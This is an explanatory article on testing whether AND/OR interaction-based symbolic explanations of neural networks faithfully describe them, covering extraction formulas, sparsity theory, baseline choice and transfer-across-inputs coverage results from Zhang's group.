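# Testing whether symbolic explanations of neural networks are faithful: transfer across inputs and across models

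## What a faithful symbolic explanation is, and why transfer was proposed as a test

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training sets those parameters so that the function turns inputs, such as sentences or photographs, into useful outputs, such as a score for each possible label. The parameters determine everything the network does, but nobody can tell from millions or billions of numbers why a particular sentence received a high score. Researchers therefore build simpler accounts of what a network does. A symbolic explanation is an account that restates the network's behaviour as explicit rules over named parts of the input. The rules may be AND and OR conditions, if-then statements, decision trees or automata (machines that step through a finite set of states as they read an input).

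It is hard to establish whether such rules describe the network or merely match its outputs. One proposed test is whether the rules transfer, meaning that the same rules reappear when extracted from other inputs or from other networks trained for the same task. Most of the direct evidence on this test comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which works mainly with AND and OR rules.

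### One prediction restated as rules

In one example from *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), a paper from Zhang's group, Andy bites Charlie and causes a slight injury. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie dies. The researchers gave this story to SaulLM-7B-Instruct, a language model trained on English legal text, and examined its score for the judgment "Assault" against Andy. The score is the log odds the model assigns to that judgment, so it rises with the probability.

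Legal experts picked ten phrases from the story. Each phrase is an input variable, a unit that the researchers can keep or mask. Masking replaces the numbers that represent the phrase inside the network with a baseline value that stands for "no information". Ten phrases, each kept or masked, give 1,024 masked inputs. The researchers computed the network's score on these and derived a list of rules from the scores. Six of the rules were:

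| Rule | Effect on the score for "Assault" | Whose conduct it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" is present | +0.47 | Andy's |
| "bit" is present | +0.33 | Andy's |
| "bit" OR "slightly injured" is present | +0.10 | Andy's |
| "with a shovel" is present | +0.93 | Bob's |
| "injuring" is present | +0.19 | Bob's |
| "death" is present | −1.04 | Bob's |

Each row is an interaction, which is an AND or OR rule over a set of input variables, with a number for its effect on the output. The papers also call interactions "concepts", "primitives" or "patterns". An AND rule fires only when all its variables are present, and an OR rule fires when at least one is. A rule's order is the number of variables in it. Most of the rules in the table have order one, which makes the AND trivial. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of order two, in which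 "strong" and "spatial" in a prompt together add 0.87 to a language model's score for the next word "variation".

The predicted score for a masked input is the sum of the effects of the rules that still fire. Masking "bit" switches off the rule worth 0.33, but the OR rule still fires because "slightly injured" remains. Masking both phrases switches off the first three rules in the table and lowers the sum by 0.90. In principle, every possible set of phrases has its own effect, but most of these effects are close to zero, so researchers keep only the salient interactions, whose absolute effect exceeds a chosen threshold.

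SaulLM's verdict on Andy was correct, but by the experts' annotation, only 41.5% of the total strength of the salient rules came from legitimate grounds for judging him. If the rules describe what the network does, this is alarming, because a legal model reached the right answer partly by relying on another man's shovel. If the rules are only a convenient summary of 1,024 scores, it is much less clear what the 41.5% measures.

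### Persuasion, fidelity and faithfulness

An explanation like this one can succeed or fail in three separate ways, and the literature often runs them together.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation's ability to persuade people plausibility, and they insist on separating it from accuracy about the model. A lawyer would probably find the list of rules more convincing without the shovel, but removing the shovel would make the list a worse description of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task with this system because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. They worry most about a judge who reads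 a convincing but false account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

One way a symbolic explanation can be faithful is by reproducing the network's outputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) calls this fidelity and defines it as how accurately the simpler model imitates the original. Fidelity is easy to measure by running both on the same inputs and comparing their outputs, but it always refers to a stated set of inputs. For interactions, that set is usually all 2^n masked versions of a single input with n variables. When the interactions add up to the network's output on every masked version, Zhang's group calls this universal matching.

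An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes how the network reaches its output: the features, layers and circuits that carry out the computation. High fidelity, meaning close agreement with the network's outputs, does not guarantee this. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the datasets Rudin studied, a rule that predicts arrest from race could mimic a model that uses other features. Rudin criticises ProPublica, the news organisation that analysed the COMPAS risk score, for overlooking this problem. Its journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS and then assumed that the features that mattered in their model also mattered in COMPAS.

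### Why nobody can check faithfulness directly

A developer can inspect every parameter of a network, but there is no agreed way to turn those parameters into a process that can be compared with a list of rules. This prevents the obvious test of comparing the rules directly with the network's real process. Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's "reasoning process" is and how anyone would compare two of them. Human graders cannot solve the problem either, because if they understood the model well enough to grade its explanations, they would not need the explanations.

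Researchers resort to indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these measures rely on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) examined tests for the explanations that language models write about their own answers. Most of these tests involve editing the input and checking how the output changes. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. A faithful explanation has to pass, but passing does not prove that an explanation is faithful, because a model could produce a matching answer and explanation through two internal routes that share no parameters.

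The objection carries over to rules derived from masked inputs, since masking is also a way of editing the input and watching the output.

### Learned pattern or mathematical rewriting?

Zhang's group faced an acute version of this problem. The group had earlier shown that the effects of all interactions add up to the network's output, and concluded that each interaction was a symbolic concept encoded by the network. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, thought this conclusion went too far, because the effects might be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes them add up to the output.

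A sentence with two input variables has four masked versions, so there are four scores to match. The AND interactions supply four numbers: a base value, an effect for each word and an effect for the pair. These four numbers can match any four scores. The same holds for any number of variables, by a formula given in the next section. An exact match is therefore possible even for an untrained network or a table of random numbers, so it cannot show whether the network learned the rules in training.

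So Li and Zhang looked for properties that learned patterns ought to have and that a bare rewriting would have no reason to show. They settled on four requirements:

- **Few interactions per input.** A rewriting may need a number for every subset of the variables. If the network really works with concepts, a small number of salient ones should account for its score. Li and Zhang appeal here to Occam's razor and to the ordinary idea of a concept, under which people represent knowledge with a few explicit items.
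- **Recurrence across inputs.** One fairly small collection of interactions should serve for many inputs of the same category. If every photograph of a face with glasses produced an entirely different set of rules, the rules would probably be noise.
- **Recurrence across networks.** If the interactions capture knowledge that the task requires, different networks trained for that task should tend to learn the same ones.
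- **A consistent direction of effect.** When the same interaction is salient in many inputs, it should nearly always push the score the same way. A rule that favours a category in half the cases and opposes it in the other half helps little with classification.

The requirement of few interactions also makes the two recurrence requirements meaningful. If nearly every subset of variables were salient in every input, any two lists would overlap heavily, and this would mean nothing. When only a few dozen interactions are salient out of a much larger number of possible ones, it takes some explanation if the same ones recur.

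The recurrence requirements became the two transfer tests. To test sample-to-sample transferability, the researcher takes one network and many inputs of one category, and extracts the salient interactions from each input. The interactions that are most often salient go into a dictionary of a chosen size. The test measures coverage, which is the share of an input's salient interactions that appear in the dictionary, averaged over the inputs. It only makes sense if a variable refers to the same thing in every input. Li and Zhang's 3D models of motorbikes meet this condition because every motorbike has a front wheel and a handle. They report that the rule joining the light, front wheel and mid frame raised the score on all five motorbikes they display.

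Model-to-model transferability holds the input fixed and changes the network. The researcher extracts salient interactions from two networks trained for the same task and computes the overlap, which is the share of the first network's salient interactions that are also salient in the second. If the first network had 20 and the second shared 14 of them, the overlap would be 0.7. The figure could differ if computed from the second network's side, since that network may have more or fewer salient interactions. Because the interactions refer to parts of the input, the researcher doesn't have to match neurons between the networks, which Li and Zhang say cannot be done directly.

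### The assumptions underneath

Li and Zhang based their argument on what a concept should be like. Three years earlier, Jacovi and Goldberg had reviewed the existing ways of evaluating faithfulness and listed the assumptions behind them. Two of those assumptions correspond closely to the transfer tests.

The *Model Assumption* is that two models "will make the same predictions if and only if" each relies on "the same reasoning process". It follows that a method of explanation is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. It also follows that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own, which is where fidelity comes in. The *Prediction Assumption* concerns a single model: on similar inputs, it "makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar". A method is then unfaithful if it explains similar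 inputs with similar outputs in different ways. (The remaining assumption, that parts of the input contribute independently of each other, is one that AND and OR rules exist to avoid.)

Jacovi and Goldberg report these assumptions as the field's working definitions without defending them, and leave it to later work to judge their merit. Each of the consequences just listed gives a condition under which a method is unfaithful. Disagreement can therefore count against a method, but proving faithfulness from the Prediction Assumption would require checking a vast number of cases, possibly the whole input space. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will pass strictly, and ask for a graded notion that would let researchers call a method faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs.

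Tests built on both assumptions predate the work on interactions. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) applied them to saliency methods, which give each input word an importance score. To test consistency across inputs, they swapped words without changing the grammar, such as "nun" for "woman" and "son" for "boy", and correlated the scores before and after. To test consistency across models, they compared a network with a smaller one trained to imitate it. They also measured plausibility by checking whether the scores were higher for the words that should matter grammatically.

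On one set of sentences about pronoun gender, a method called SmoothGrad passed the plausibility check in 98.4% of cases with an LSTM, an older type of language network, and in 99.4% with a Transformer, the type behind current language models. The correlation between original and copy was only 0.07 to 0.14 for the LSTM, against 0.58 to 0.66 for the Transformer. The consistency test thus showed a large difference between the two networks where the plausibility check showed almost none. The reason for the LSTM's low correlation is less clear. SmoothGrad may have failed, or the smaller LSTM may have learned to give similar answers in another way, in which case the Model Assumption failed.

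That ambiguity is worse for the transfer tests on interactions, which fit both assumptions less well. Ding and Koehn's copy was trained to imitate the original, whereas Li and Zhang's networks share only a task. They may disagree on particular inputs, and the Model Assumption does not require them to reason alike on those inputs. Two motorbikes from one category also differ far more than two sentences with one noun swapped. A low score could therefore mean either that the extraction is poor or that the networks or inputs call for different rules.

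A high score is also open to doubt because a procedure that returned the same rules for every network would transfer perfectly and explain nothing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that a check must be able to refute an explanation, and cites earlier findings that some explanation methods give the same output even when the model's weights are randomised. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) showed that explanations deliberately manipulated to make an unfair model look fair can also transfer to new data and other models.

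### From requirement to evidence

Li and Zhang state in their conclusion that their experiments prove the faithfulness of the extracted interactions, but they also concede there that it is "still hard to say" that interactions are an essential explanation of a network. Elsewhere they note that a theoretical proof that networks learn transferable concepts may not exist.

Part of the trouble is that papers use the word "faithful" in different senses. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023), a technical note by the same two researchers, counts a measure of interactions as faithful if the effects reconstruct the output for any subset of the input variables, which is fidelity by the definitions above. A year later, in *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024) listed four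 properties that they said guarantee faithfulness: sparsity, universal matching, transferability and discrimination (the consistent direction of effect). The list includes universal matching, even though that property had prompted the original worry.

Zhang, Ren and Lou (August 2026) made the strongest statement so far in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. In the abstract, they present the transferability of interactions across samples and models as demonstrating their faithfulness, along with their ability to explain how well networks generalise. In the body of the paper, they also argue for faithfulness on the separate grounds of fidelity and conciseness. They are more modest in the discussion, where they describe AND and OR rules as one possible representation among others and say the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the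 true function" that the network computes. They also attribute interactions to the network as a whole and not to particular neurons or circuits, so they do not explain which parts of the network carry out a given rule.

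## Extracting the rules: AND and OR interactions

Extraction takes one trained network and one input, and turns the network's scores on masked versions of that input into a list of rules. The list for SaulLM came from a procedure with six steps:

1. Choose a single output score for the rules to explain.
2. Choose the n input variables to keep or mask.
3. Choose the baseline value that replaces a masked variable.
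4. Run the network on all 2^n masked inputs and record the scores.
5. Compute an effect for every set of variables.
6. Set a threshold, and keep the interactions whose absolute effect exceeds it.

Only step 4 is entirely mechanical. Every other step involves a choice that can change which rules come out.

### The output score

A classifier gives each category a probability p. Li and Zhang convert p to log odds, log(p/(1−p)), as do Zhang and colleagues. The log odds are 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.99. For an image, p is the probability of the correct category, and for a language model, it is the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) that the model predicts.

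The scale matters because the effects of the rules must sum to the network's output. Suppose that the log odds start at 0 and that two words each add 2, whether or not the other word is present. On this scale there are two rules of order one and no rule for the pair. On the probability scale, the same network's output is 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either word alone and 0.98 with both. The second word adds much less than the first, so the change of scale alone creates a rule for the pair, with an effect of −0.28.

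### Computing AND effects

Let N be the set of all n variables, and let v(x_T) be the network's score when the variables in T are present and the rest are masked. The effect of the AND rule over a set S is

I(S|x) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(x_T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set ∅. |S| is the number of variables in S. A score is added if T leaves out an even number of S's variables and subtracted if that number is odd. The economist John Harsanyi introduced this quantity in 1963 to measure interactions between players in a game, and the papers often call it the Harsanyi dividend.

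For a single variable a, the formula gives v(a) − v(∅), the change in score from adding a to a fully masked input. For a pair, it gives v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅), the effect of adding both variables minus the sum of their separate effects.

Take an invented network that scores how positive the phrase "not very good" is:

| Words kept | Score | Calculation of the AND effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
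| none | 0 | base value | 0 |
| not | −0.5 | −0.5 − 0 | −0.5 |
| very | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| good | 2 | 2 − 0 | 2 |
| not, very | −0.5 | −0.5 + 0.5 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| not, good | −1 | −1 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 | −2.5 |
| very, good | 3 | 3 − 0 − 2 + 0 | 1 |
| not, very, good | −1.5 | −1.5 − (−0.5 − 1 + 3) + (−0.5 + 0 + 2) − 0 | −1.5 |

"Good" adds 2 to the score by itself. "Very" adds nothing by itself but adds 1 when it strengthens "good", and combining "not" with "good" subtracts 2.5. The rules for single words and pairs add up to 0, but the network's score for the full phrase is −1.5, so the three-word rule must contribute −1.5.

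All the effects sum to −1.5, the score of the full phrase. For "not good", the rules that still fire have effects of −0.5, 2 and −2.5, which sum to −1, the score in the table.

### Why the rules always match

This agreement is called universal matching. For any set S of kept variables, the effects of all subsets of S add up to v(x_S). The proof substitutes the formula for each effect, which gives a sum of scores v(x_L) over the subsets L of S. Each score appears once for every set T with L ⊆ T ⊆ S, with the sign (−1)^{|T|−|L|}.

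Let m be the number of variables in S but not in L. The number of ways to choose a T with j more variables than L is C(m,j), the number of ways to pick j things out of m. The total weight on v(x_L) is therefore Σ_j C(m,j)(−1)^j, which equals (1−1)^m. This is 0 unless m is 0, so all the scores cancel except the one where L is S, which leaves v(x_S).

The proof doesn't require v to be a neural network, so the rules can match a table of random numbers just as well. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Zhang's group, concedes that universal matching is "not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness. A good match is informative only if it takes far fewer rules than there are scores.

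Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* that if each score contains independent noise with variance σ², the noise in an effect of order k has variance 2^k σ². At order ten, the standard deviation of the noise is 32 times that of a single score. Random scores therefore produce large effects for nearly every set of variables. With ten variables, the total strength of these effects peaks around order six, because the noise grows with the order while the number of possible sets is largest at order five. Ren, Zhang and colleagues find a similar pattern in untrained networks, where interactions of medium order dominate.

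### OR rules and the sparse fit

Some simple rules look complicated when written with AND alone. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, give the example of a network that recognises sky if any one of several patches is blue. With ten patches, it takes 1,023 AND rules to express this single OR rule. Each patch adds the effect, each pair subtracts it to avoid double counting, and so on up to the set of all ten.

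The OR formula starts from the full input and removes variables. For a non-empty set S, it is

I_or(S|x) = −Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(x_{N∖T})

where N∖T means every variable except those in T. For "not" in the example, this gives −1.5 − 3 = −4.5, the change from "very good" to "not very good". An OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and present states swapped, so OR rules also match every score without help from AND rules. For "not very good", however, they do it clumsily. All seven OR effects are non-zero and their absolute values total 13.5, compared with five non-zero AND effects that total 7.5.

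Researchers therefore use both kinds of rule, at the price that the same scores now have more than one correct description. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* splits each score into one part for AND rules and another for OR rules, applies the matching formula to each, and adjusts the split until the total absolute effect is as small as possible. Zhang and colleagues state the 2026 version as one problem:

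minimise Σ_{S⊆N} (|I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)|), subject to |h(x′) − v(x′)| ≤ ε for every masked input x′

Here h(x′) is the score that the rules predict. The tolerance ε is 2% of the average absolute difference between the scores of a full input and its fully masked version. Penalising the sum of absolute effects tends to push small effects to exactly zero, as in LASSO regression.

The tolerance is there mainly because of noise. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) states that a small amount of noise in the output can significantly change the extracted interactions, especially high-order ones. An exact fit would need spurious rules to reproduce that noise.

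The group used to be wary of this kind of optimisation. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) computed effects with the AND formula and then deleted unimportant ones, rather than optimising the effects directly, because effects found by direct optimisation "usually lack sufficient support for their physical meanings". The later fit still uses the AND and OR formulas, but applies them to parts of the score that the optimiser has chosen to make the list short. The list is therefore short partly because of the method, and working out how much the method contributes takes some care.

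### How short the lists are

Ren, Li and colleagues found that 10 to 100 AND rules were enough to approximate the output of most of their networks. Li and Zhang reported about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input for networks that classified tables, images and 3D shapes.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported results for more recent models. They tested image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, a 3D shape classifier on 100 motorbikes, and language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences. Ten variables allow 2,048 AND and OR effects. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models and did not depend much on model size.

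They then kept only the 100 strongest interactions for each input, added a constant to compensate for the missing ones, and compared the resulting predictions with the network's scores on all masked inputs. R², the share of the variation in the scores that the rules account for, averaged 0.997 across models. With ten variables, about a hundred numbers therefore reproduce 1,024 scores almost perfectly.

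The sparse fit could not produce such short lists for arbitrary scores. It has roughly two adjustable effects per score, which gives it some freedom to shorten the list. But a list with far fewer than 1,024 rules can match only special score tables, and a random table is almost never one of them. A tolerance of 2% barely helps if the scores vary by much more than that. The short lists therefore reflect a real property of how these networks respond to masking.

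The extracted rules may not reflect anything very interesting, though. For example, a network that only adds up the separate effects of ten words yields ten rules of order one and a perfect fit.

The counts also depend on the threshold, which differs between papers. Li and Zhang kept interactions above 5% of the largest absolute effect on that input, so one very strong interaction can raise the threshold enough to exclude many others. Ren, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 3% of the average change in score between fully masked and full inputs, and the 2026 paper also uses its 2% tolerance as the threshold. The similarity between "20 to 80" and "10.2 to 79.1" is therefore partly coincidental, because the two ranges count different things.

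Some evidence also suggests that the formula finds the right rules when they are known. Ren, Li and colleagues tested it on functions such as x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, where each variable is 0 or 1, so each product is an AND rule. They extracted as many rules as each function contained, then divided the number of rules that appeared in both the extracted and true lists by the number that appeared in either. The formula scored 1.00, a perfect match, on one set of functions. The Shapley interaction index, an older measure from game theory, scored 0.61.

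They also trained two small networks to imitate functions built from AND and OR rules, and scored 0.97 and 0.98 on those. This test assumes that a network that has learned a function computes it using the function's rules. The test shows that extraction recovers the rules behind a set of output scores, but the networks could have computed those outputs another way.

### Do the 2026 criteria explain the sparsity?

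Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the short lists. It relies on the average score over all masked inputs that keep exactly k variables, written v̄^(k). With ten variables, there are eleven of these averages, from v̄^(0) for the fully masked input to v̄^(10) for the full one. The explanation has two criteria:

- **Monotonicity:** v̄^(k) rises as k rises. On average, the network becomes more confident as it receives more of the input.
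- **Smoothness:** the average does not speed up or slow down abruptly. Formally, |v̄^(k+2) − 2v̄^(k+1) + v̄^(k)| is at most C/n, for some constant C.

"Not very good" fails the monotonicity criterion because its average score rises from 0 to 0.5, stays there, and then falls to −1.5 when the whole phrase is present. Its rules are also not sparse, since five of the seven possible AND effects are non-zero.

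The criteria lead to a limit on the number of salient interactions because the averages depend only on the total effect at each order, regardless of which sets carry it. Every AND rule of order k fires in the same share of the masked inputs that keep a given number of variables, and the same is true of OR rules.

Let M be the smallest sum of absolute order totals that reproduces the averages to within ε. Positive and negative rules of the same order partly cancel in these totals, so the absolute effects of the individual rules add up to more. Let η, between 0 and 1, be the sum of the absolute order totals divided by the sum of all absolute effects. If the absolute order totals sum to M, the absolute effects sum to M/η. Each salient interaction has an absolute effect of at least ε, so there can be at most M/(ηε) of them.

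The weak point is η, which the criteria do not determine. Zhang and colleagues measured its distribution on interactions they had already extracted, rather than deriving it. For language models, the mean was 0.376 and η exceeded 0.1 on over 96.6% of inputs. For image classifiers, the mean was 0.247 and η exceeded 0.1 on over 86.9% of inputs.

It is easy to construct a case where both criteria hold but the list is long. For example, one can add random noise to the scores of a network that satisfies both criteria, choosing the noise so that it averages to zero across masked inputs that keep the same number of variables. None of the averages change, so both criteria still hold and M stays the same. But the noise creates many effects that cancel in the order totals, so η shrinks and the limit grows. The criteria therefore guarantee a short list only for networks whose rules do not cancel too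 much, and the amount of cancellation has to be measured.

Even with typical values of η, the limit is loose. If the full input scores 1, the fully masked input scores 0 and ε is 0.02, the order totals must add up to at least 0.98, so M is at least 0.98. At the language models' mean η, the formula allows at least 130 salient interactions. That is far below 2,048 but well above the experimental averages of 10.2 to 79.1.

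An earlier theorem has the same weakness. Ren, Gao and colleagues assumed that there are no interactions above some maximum order, that v̄^(k) rises with k, and that masking does not reduce the average too steeply. Under these assumptions, the number of salient interactions grows roughly as a power of n, again divided by a measure of cancellation. In their comparison with real networks, they set the maximum order at nine for ten variables, which excluded only the single rule that involves all ten. The average counts were well below the limits:

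| Network | Salient interactions | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 30.1 | 184.2 |
| Small network for tabular data | 54.4 | 229.1 |

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) still cite this older theorem's three assumptions to justify the sparsity of their interactions.

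Ren, Gao and colleagues also checked what happens when monotonicity fails. It held for 84.5% to 89.9% of 1,000 sentences, depending on the language model. The remaining sentences had longer lists of salient interactions, as the theory predicts: 43 instead of 29 for OPT-1.3B, 80 instead of 51 for LLaMA-7B and 66 instead of 30 for Aquila-7B. But 80 out of 1,024 is still short, so monotonicity cannot be the main reason the lists are short.

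The method fails completely on some tasks. Ren, Gao and colleagues mention a network that judges whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The average score jumps up and down instead of rising, and every set of variables gets a sizeable effect, which roughly doubles with each added variable. Yet "answer yes if the number of ones is odd" is a very short rule, so a long list of interactions may only mean that AND and OR are poorly suited to describing what the network does.

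### Choosing the variables

Every extra variable doubles the number of masked inputs, so researchers usually stop at about ten. Zhang and colleagues divided each photograph into a grid of 25 blocks. Masking every combination of blocks would take over 33 million runs per photograph, so they masked only the ten blocks with the strongest average activation and left the other fifteen in place. To test the two criteria, they instead merged neighbouring blocks into thirteen larger variables, which takes 8,192 runs and covers the whole grid.

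If some variables are never masked, the rules extracted for the others change. Suppose only "very" and "good" are masked in "not very good", so that "not" is always present. The effect of "good" then changes from 2 to v(not good) − v(not), or −0.5, and the effect of the pair "very good" changes from 1 to −0.5. In general, each reported effect is the sum of the set's own effect and all its interactions with the variables left in place. The "fully masked" photograph still shows 15 of its 25 blocks, so each effect reported for the photographs is the sum of 32,768 effects that a full analysis would list separately.

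People also decide where the boundaries between variables lie. For motorbikes, the variables are nine annotated parts, such as the seat and the front wheel. For faces, they are nine annotated regions, and for language models they are words and phrases that researchers hand-picked as meaningful. These choices make the rules easy to read and possible to compare across inputs, but they also mean that some of the rules' meaning comes from the annotators. If a network relies on a texture that runs across the seat and the gas tank, the method can only represent it as a rule about the seat and the gas tank. Ren, Zhang and colleagues avoided hand-picking by using ten random patches for each image, but these patches have no names that carry over from one photograph to another.

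### Choosing the baseline

Masking is supposed to remove the information in a variable without adding anything new. Li and Zhang replaced table columns and most image regions with their average over the dataset. They set the pixels of handwritten digits to zero and moved the points of a masked motorbike part to the centre of the object. For photographs, Zhang and colleagues masked the output of an early layer of the network.

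A poor baseline can split one rule into many. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* with the function w(p − 2)(q − 3), where p is 3, q is 4 and w is a constant. With baselines of 2 for p and 3 for q, masking either variable makes the function zero, so the whole output is one AND rule with effect w. With a baseline of 1 for both, the function has a base value of 2w and effects of −4w for p, −3w for q and 6w for the pair. These still add up to w because universal matching holds for every baseline, so a perfect match does not show that the baseline is right. In functions of this type, m wrong baselines can turn one rule into as many as 2^m.

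Ren, Zhou and colleagues compared common baselines by measuring how much of the original effects survived masking and how much new effect appeared. Lower numbers are better:

| Baseline | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values that are likely given the rest of the image | 0.38 | 0.40 |
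| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Zero was the worst baseline for digits and the average was the worst for photographs, so neither is a safe default. Li and Zhang's experiments on digits used zero. The learned baseline did best, which is unsurprising because the researchers defined the ideal baseline as the one that gives the simplest explanation and then trained towards it. Ren, Li and colleagues likewise adjusted baselines within a narrow range around the average to reduce the total absolute effect, and got sparser rules. They acknowledge that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as the network.

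### Inputs the network has never encountered

With ten variables, all but one of the 1,024 scores come from artificial inputs; the exception is the score for the real input. A photograph with grey squares or a sentence with seven missing phrases may be unlike anything in the training data, so there is no particular reason to expect the network to respond sensibly to it. Masks can also create new patterns. Ren, Zhou and colleagues describe how blacking out a bird's forehead, eyes and beak might produce a black line that the network reacts to.

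They also argue that people should judge a mask by whether it removes the existing effects without creating new ones, rather than by its looks, because an input that seems strange to a person may not trigger any unusual features in the network. In one of their experiments, white-noise images triggered far fewer salient interactions than normal images did, which suggests that strange inputs do not automatically produce strong rules.

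Zhang and colleagues calculated the R² of 0.997 on the same masked inputs from which they extracted the rules. It therefore shows that the rules predict the effect of masking "good", but not whether they predict the effect of replacing "good" with "bad".

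## Testing across inputs: do the same rules recur?

Extraction produces a list of rules for one input at a time, and another input from the same category may yield a quite different list. The sample-to-sample test measures how well a single dictionary covers the rules from all the inputs in that category.

### Computing coverage

Li and Zhang devised the test in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues used it again in 2026. The researcher first picks a category and aligns the variables, so that "variable 3" means the same thing (the handle, say) in every input. Let Ω_x be the set of salient interactions extracted from input x, and let D_k be the dictionary of the k interactions that are salient in the most inputs. The coverage is then

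ρ(k) = average over x of |D_k ∩ Ω_x| / |Ω_x|

Here is an invented example with three motorbikes and a dictionary of two:

| Motorbike | Salient interactions | In the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| A | {light, front wheel}, {seat}, {handle} | 2 of 3 |
| B | {light, front wheel}, {seat} | 2 of 2 |
| C | {light, front wheel}, {gas tank}, {back wheel}, {handle, seat} | 1 of 4 |

The pair {light, front wheel} is salient on all three motorbikes and {seat} is salient on two. Each other interaction is salient on only one, so D_2 contains {light, front wheel} and {seat}. The coverage ρ(2) is the average of 2/3, 1 and 1/4, which is 0.64. Enlarging the dictionary never lowers the score. With k = 6, the dictionary contains every interaction in the table, so the coverage is 1.

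When the dictionary is much longer than each input's list of salient interactions, high coverage is weaker evidence that the same interactions recur across inputs. Two inputs could each have 25 salient interactions, all in a dictionary of 100, and share none.

### Computing consistency of direction

Coverage also ignores the sign of an effect. If {light, front wheel} raised the motorbike score on A and lowered it on B, both would still count as recurrences. Li and Zhang therefore measure consistency of direction separately. Let m⁺ be the number of inputs in which S is salient and raises the score for the category, and let m⁻ be the number in which it is salient and lowers it. Then

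β(S) = max(m⁺, m⁻) / (m⁺ + m⁻)

A rule that raises the score on nine motorbikes and lowers it on one has a β of 0.9. A rule that consistently lowers the score also has a high β. On Li and Zhang's motorbikes, for example, the interaction between the handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered the score.

The lowest possible β is 0.5, when the signs split evenly, but random signs give a higher value on average. The expected β is then 0.75 for a rule that is salient in three inputs and about 0.62 for one that is salient in ten. A rule that is salient in only one input automatically gets 1. Li and Zhang reduce this problem by weighting each rule by its frequency when they average β, so rare rules have little effect on the average.

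### The results

Li and Zhang trained networks on six datasets and analysed one category, or part of one, from each:

| Dataset | Inputs analysed | Variables | Inputs with hand-annotated parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Finished games that X won with the middle row | Nine cells | None needed |
| Wi-fi | Signal readings from one indoor location | Signal strengths | None needed |
| MNIST | Handwritten threes | Parts of the digit | 100 |
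| CelebA | Faces with glasses | Nine facial regions | 50 |
| CUB | Birds | Eight body parts | 20 |
| ShapeNet | 3D models of motorbikes | Nine parts | 100 |

Dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient interactions in an input. The weighted average of β, the share of an interaction's occurrences that push the score in the same direction, was usually above 0.8. For frequent interactions, random signs would give a much lower value, but at 0.8, one occurrence in five pushes the score the other way.

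For the coverage result, Li and Zhang counted only interactions whose effect was more than 10% of the strongest effect in each input. With the 5% threshold that they used to count salient interactions, they needed 40 to 150 interactions to reach the same coverage. The weaker rules evidently recur less reliably, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without its threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tested two networks. For a ResNet-50 image classifier trained to detect glasses, a dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions on 50 CelebA faces. For PointNet, which classifies 3D shapes, 100 interactions covered 68.7% of those on 100 ShapeNet motorbikes. Both experiments used nine annotated parts. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2023 because the extraction method and the threshold both changed.

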